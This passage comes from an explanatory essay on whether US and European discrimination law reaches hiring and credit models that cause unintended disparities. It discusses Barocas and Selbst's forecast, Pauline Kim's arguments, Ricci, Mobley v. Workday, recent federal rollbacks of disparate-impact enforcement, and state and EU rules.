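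In its final report (2024), published under the same title, Relman Colfax says that in its experience a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is common. Lenders have usually already searched for the model that scores highest on their chosen measure, so an alternative will often score a little lower. The more hopeful experiments started from a typical model rather than the best one, so their results may not hold for these lenders. Relman Colfax also found that an alternative could be almost indistinguishable from Upstart's model at predicting default alone. Upstart wanted to predict early repayment too, so the size of the loss depended on what it counted as accuracy. According to Protect Borrowers, Upstart offered its own alternative, which it thought could substantially reduce the approval disparities, but Relman Colfax did not validate it.

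To measure more directly how much the gap can narrow without a loss of accuracy, a lender could have its usual model and a less discriminatory one score the same new applicants. It could calculate each model's selection-rate gap immediately. To compare accuracy, it would need outcomes only for applicants on whom the models disagree, because the models are either both right or both wrong about everyone else. Suppose each model would approve 2,500 people whom the other would refuse. If the lender approved all 5,000, it could compare the two groups' repayment rates. With about 85 percent repaying, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points.

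The lender would have to choose both models before the trial, starting from the best model it could otherwise find. It would also have to report how the change affected both error rates and approvals. Several lenders would need to take part, since the results could depend on their data and customers. Loans can take years to repay, and a lender may replace both models in that time, as Upstart did before its monitor had finished. It would therefore make more sense to repeat the comparison at each update and judge the search method rather than one pair of models.

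## Whether the law reaches discrimination that nobody intended

An employer may prefer its own model even when it could use a less discriminatory one, and the law determines whether anyone can make it switch. Barocas and Selbst's 2016 essay predicted that Title VII would excuse much of the accidental harm caused by data mining. They wrote that unless there was a practical way to show that a model's correlations were spurious, the statute "would appear to bless its use".

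### The forecast

A rejected applicant who alleges disparate treatment usually has to prove a discriminatory motive. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant tries to show that it is a pretext. An employer that uses a model can point to the applicant's low score. Unless somebody rigged the model or gave it the protected characteristic as an input, the score was the real reason, and the claim fails.

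That leaves disparate impact, which requires an employer to justify a model that produces a disparity. In their testimony to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst explained that the first issue is whether the trait the model predicts matters for the job. If it doesn't, the employer loses, however accurate the model is. Most employers can avoid losing on this issue by predicting something like sales or length of service.

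The next issue is whether the model predicts the trait well enough. Under the EEOC's Guidelines, a correlation with job performance can be enough. But an employer that predicts a personal quality, such as honesty, must also show that the quality relates to important parts of the work. Courts disagree about how strict to be, but a predictive test need not be perfect. Barocas and Selbst therefore expected that most models employers bothered to use would pass.

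With enough records, even a nearly useless model can pass a test of statistical significance. Suppose a vendor trains a model on 100,000 workers, and the model's scores have a correlation of 0.01 with the workers' sales. The scores account for one ten-thousandth of the variation in sales, yet chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong less than once in 500 times. For reasons like this, *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, proposes that courts ask whether relying on a correlation is reasonable instead of whether the correlation is statistically significant.

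Some courts skip formal validation and ask whether a requirement makes common sense. Barocas and Selbst noted that this might help applicants, because a model's correlations often fail that test. One study found that workers who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the one already on the computer. A judge might reject browser choice as a hiring criterion even if a validation study supported it.

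The applicant's last chance is to show that the employer "refuses" a less discriminatory alternative. In the last section's hypothetical, two models each made 48 errors, but the ratio of selection rates was 0.6 for the first and 0.82 for the second. An applicant who sued over the first model would have to find the second, usually without the employer's data. The employer could reply that it can't have refused a model it didn't know about. That reply would be much weaker if the applicant produced the second model during the lawsuit and the employer still kept the first.

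### Where the forecast is strongest

Barocas and Selbst thought the law would deal differently with the two kinds of model they had described to the EEOC. A model that is "too good", such as one that predicts turnover from commuting distance, is valid under the Guidelines because it is accurate, and fixing its errors would not help. A court would have to decide only whether the trait matters enough to the job to justify the disparity.

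Courts should find it easier to condemn a model that is "not good enough", because the obvious alternative is to repair it. But prejudiced labels can make a faulty model look accurate. A court that sees a disparity without knowing which step caused it will struggle to say what the employer should have done instead. And an employer that bought its software from a vendor may be unable to change it. Barocas and Selbst concluded that courts would be certain to reject faulty models only under a much stricter standard of necessity, which would require a test to measure a minimum requirement for the job. That standard would also stop nearly all data mining, which they didn't want.

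The forecast is more convincing for accurate models than for faulty ones. Later research showed that a firm can often find a less discriminatory model by retraining at little expense, so an applicant who gets the firm's data no longer has to identify what went wrong. *"Big Data" and Employment Discrimination* (2016) had already suggested that less discriminatory alternatives might become more important in the age of big data, although courts had decided few cases on that basis.

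*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply to Barocas and Selbst written as a fictional court opinion, is more optimistic about the law's reach, even over accurate models. The court requires the employer to explain why its scores are related to good work, and does not accept correlation alone. This would rule out the browser model unless the employer could explain why browsers matter. It would do less to prevent the use of commuting distance, because it is easy to explain why a long commute makes people quit.

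### Remedies that consider race

Barocas and Selbst also feared that *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about New Haven's firefighters, had made remedies risky. The table gives the results of the two promotion exams that the city discarded, as reported in Kim's *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017).

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the lieutenant's exam | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
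| Eligible for the 8 lieutenant vacancies | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the captain's exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Eligible for the 7 captain vacancies | 7 | 0 | 2 |

These pass rates fall far short of the four-fifths rule, but the Supreme Court found no strong evidence that the city would have lost a disparate-impact case, because the exams were job related. An employer with a predictive model could be in the same position. The better its model predicts, the weaker its evidence that it would lose such a case, and so the weaker its legal justification for abandoning the model because of race. Barocas and Selbst thought that even a new statute against biased models might conflict with *Ricci*, since nobody can diagnose a disparity without considering group membership.

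Pauline Kim, a law professor, thinks they overstated the problem. Some of the firefighters in *Ricci* had given up part-time work or paid for help with studying, because the city had announced that the exam would decide who was promoted. Job applicants don't study for a model whose features they don't know, and they have no right to be judged by a particular model. The majority in *Ricci* also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. Kim infers that an employer may measure a model's racial effects and replace it for future applicants. Otherwise, an employer would lose its freedom to change its hiring methods as soon as it learned that they harmed a protected group.

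Kim's argument strongly supports comparing several models before using any of them. It is weaker if the employer has already started using one. Suppose a firm scores 200 applicants, tells 60 of them that they have an interview, then switches models because of the racial gap and withdraws ten of the invitations. Those ten applicants are in a position rather like that of the firefighters. The argument also gives little protection to an employer that sets a separate cut-off for each racial group, because that treats individual applicants differently by race.

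### Kim's reading of the statute

Kim also rejects the forecast itself. A clause in Title VII makes it unlawful to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Lawyers usually treat this clause as the source of disparate-impact law. Kim argues that the clause directly forbids what she calls classification bias, the use of a classification scheme, such as a model, that worsens inequality between protected groups.

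Kim bases her argument on the statute's wording and history. The clause covers actions that employers take towards groups, and it contains no business necessity defense. When Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, it put the rules in a new subsection and left the older clause unchanged. Kim also cites *Wards Cove* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries where white workers held most of the skilled jobs and nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled ones. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that workers might challenge their segregated dormitories under the clause without showing a disparate impact on hiring or promotion.

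The 1991 subsection is also the main obstacle to this reading. It provides that a claim "based on disparate impact" succeeds "only if" the claimant follows the steps Congress set out. A judge could easily decide that classification bias is disparate impact under another name. Kim's fallback is for courts to keep the existing doctrine but adapt it to data mining.

Kim would change what each side has to prove. A disparity in the training data would be enough to start a case. The employer would then have to show that errors, unrepresentative samples or badly chosen variables were not biasing the model, because the employer has the data and the applicant doesn't. If nobody could tell which features produced the scores, a correlation would not be enough to justify using the model. Kim gives the example of a study that linked liking curly fries on Facebook to intelligence, which is probably a coincidence.

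Kim would also let employers defend a model by pointing to the final result of the hiring process, because this encourages them to check the whole process. The Supreme Court rejected this "bottom-line" defense by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A written exam had excluded a disproportionate number of Black employees from promotion, but the employer later promoted 22.9 percent of the Black candidates who had taken the exam and 13.5 percent of the white ones. The objection to the defense is that a capable person whom a faulty model rejects gains nothing when the firm later promotes somebody else from the same group.

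Kim doubted that lawsuits would be enough even under her reading. People rarely know that a model rejected them, experts are expensive, and a court would probably order the firm to change its model without awarding much money. The EEOC could sue instead, but it was receiving nearly 100,000 complaints a year. She suggested that regulators might approve models in advance, as they do drugs, or publish standards that would protect employers who followed them.

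### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important test so far is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, a software vendor. Mobley claimed that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software.

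That ruling partly addresses one of Barocas and Selbst's worries, because a vendor can repair a model that its customers cannot. Kim had left open whether vendors are liable. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective action by opting in individually.

On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' added claims. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs elsewhere because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). At a hearing earlier that month, she had called the company's contrary argument "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. If the law of each applicant's home state or country applied instead, Workday might be subject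 to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

The judge also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies, such as gaps in their employment history. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly covers selection criteria that "tend to screen out" people with disabilities, so this claim may be easier to apply to a model than one under Title VII. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that the allegations are false and that its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

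The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two responses that Workday filed on 10 November 2026. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If she agreed, those people would have to sue individually, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). A hearing on both matters is set for 9 March 2027.

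Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people in the collective. Two companies built the three features at issue, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it.

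That last comparison proves little, because most job applications fail. If an employer rejects 97 percent of younger applicants and 98.5 percent of older ones, the older applicants have half the chance of a job, but nearly everybody in both groups will report a rejection. The missing data are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Barocas and Selbst expected cases like this to fail because the employer could justify its model, but after nearly four years the parties are still arguing about which applicants the software scored.

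### What other investigations lacked

Other cases have also ended without testing the forecast. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) analysed 15 American lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions. At least six ended in settlements, which leave no ruling on whether a predictive model is justified. Some cases also involved a simpler kind of discrimination. The tutoring company iTutor, for instance, allegedly used age and sex directly, with software that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

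The case against SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, is closer to what Barocas and Selbst had in mind. Applicants in Massachusetts objected that its score relied on credit histories, which are worse on average for Black and Hispanic people, and did not account for the payment that a housing voucher guarantees the landlord. The model is arguably "not good enough", because a voucher holder's old debts are weak evidence about rent that the government will pay. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million in 2024 and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders.

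Chien and colleagues identified five problems that investigators face and that research on fair algorithms has not solved.

| Problem | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Finding an equally accurate, less discriminatory model | Homeowners suing State Farm asked whether it could process claims in a less discriminatory way |
| Following bias from one score into another | SafeRent's tenant score included credit scores |
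| Measuring the disparity in a complex system | Meta agreed to build a new system to reduce demographic skew in who sees housing ads |
| Working with incomplete records | Borrowers suing Navy Federal Credit Union relied on research that used public mortgage data |
| Not knowing people's group membership | Allstate kept no record of its customers' race, so it could not notify those affected |

Investigators often deal with the last problem by estimating race from surnames and addresses, but mistakes in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the groups are the same size and the estimates are right for 80 percent of each, the approval rate will be 76 percent for people labelled white and 64 percent for those labelled Black. The ratio rises to 0.84, so a lender that fails the four-fifths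 rule appears to pass it.

Chien and colleagues acknowledge that their list of 15 cases is incomplete, so the pattern of outcomes may not hold generally. Work on less discriminatory algorithms has narrowed the first gap since their search ended in May 2025, but most of that work assumes access to the firm's data, which investigators lack.

### The federal government's retreat

Barocas and Selbst had urged the EEOC to learn how to examine models, but in April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order also told agencies to give enforcement low priority. Its effect depends on who besides federal agencies can sue.

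| Area | Federal action | Private lawsuits over disparate impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | The EEOC moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints in September 2025 | Title VII expressly allows them |
| Credit | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 that the credit discrimination law does not cover disparate impact | The Supreme Court has never decided |
| Housing | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rules | The Supreme Court allowed them in 2015 |
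| Programmes with federal funding | The Justice Department deleted its disparate-impact rules in December 2025 | The Supreme Court ruled them out in 2001 |

The government argues that the doctrine treats any difference in outcomes as a sign of discrimination, and so pushes employers to balance their workforces by race instead of hiring on merit. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel used the same reasoning against the EEOC's Guidelines. Critics reply that an employer can keep any practice it can justify, and that the Supreme Court meant the doctrine to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". A president also cannot repeal what Congress wrote into Title VII.

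The government's concern about incentives has merit, because an employer that fears a lawsuit can protect itself by watching its selection rates, and Kim's bottom-line defense would strengthen that incentive. But the alternative is to rely on proof of intent, and Barocas and Selbst's forecast suggests that this would miss most of the harm.

The Office of Legal Counsel's demand for an equally effective alternative would also make the third step harder for applicants. The Supreme Court had set a similar requirement in *Wards Cove* and had counted cost as part of effectiveness. Kim points out that Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. This counts against the government's reading, but judges already disagreed about the standard before 1989, so Congress did not settle it. The standard could decide cases where a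 less discriminatory model is 1 or 2 percent less accurate.

The planned withdrawal of the Guidelines might help employers less than they hope, since Barocas and Selbst's forecast relied partly on them. Without the Guidelines, courts would have to use the statute and earlier cases to work out what "job related" means for a model. Kim thinks the Guidelines were irrelevant to data mining because the EEOC wrote them for conventional tests.

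### State and European law

Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make evidence of bias testing relevant to an employer's defense. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to Mills. Employers there cannot blame the software, but they may still be able to argue that it predicts good work.

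New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for a violation. Mills reports that the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of some AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, then postponed the law's start date, which had been set for February 2026. By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids building or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent.

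These differences may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and singled out Colorado's for criticism.

European law has long covered indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. An employer must show that a practice serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Because the practice must be necessary, courts have a reason to ask about alternatives, and the applicant does not have to prove that the employer refused one.

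The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems for hiring and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk, and their developers must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The version adopted in 2024 also lets these developers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, but only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

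This partly addresses the problem investigators had with Allstate, and it resembles the old idea of giving group membership to auditors but not to the people making decisions. But it only permits developers to use the data and doesn't specify which gap they should close. The duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

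### Rulings that would test the forecast

An American appeals court could confirm Barocas and Selbst's forecast by accepting a correlation that nobody can explain as justification for a model with a large disparity. If the court demanded an explanation, or made the employer prove that faulty data had not caused the disparity, the forecast would have been too pessimistic. Testing their view of accurate models would require a separate case in which both sides agreed that the model predicted well and that the trait mattered.

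A court would also have to decide whether an employer "refuses" an alternative when it rejects one that the applicant built for the lawsuit, and how much accuracy the employer must give up. Courts could settle the dispute over *Ricci* only if someone sued after losing a job because a firm switched to a less discriminatory model. The Supreme Court could make these questions irrelevant by holding disparate-impact liability unconstitutional. Justice Scalia raised that possibility in *Ricci*, but the Court has not decided the issue.

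The Workday case may not produce any of these rulings soon. The hearing in March 2027 is about whether applicants can sue as a group. If they win that right, Workday will have a strong reason to settle before a judge decides whether its software is job related. The age claims face a further obstacle, because two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that the age discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants.
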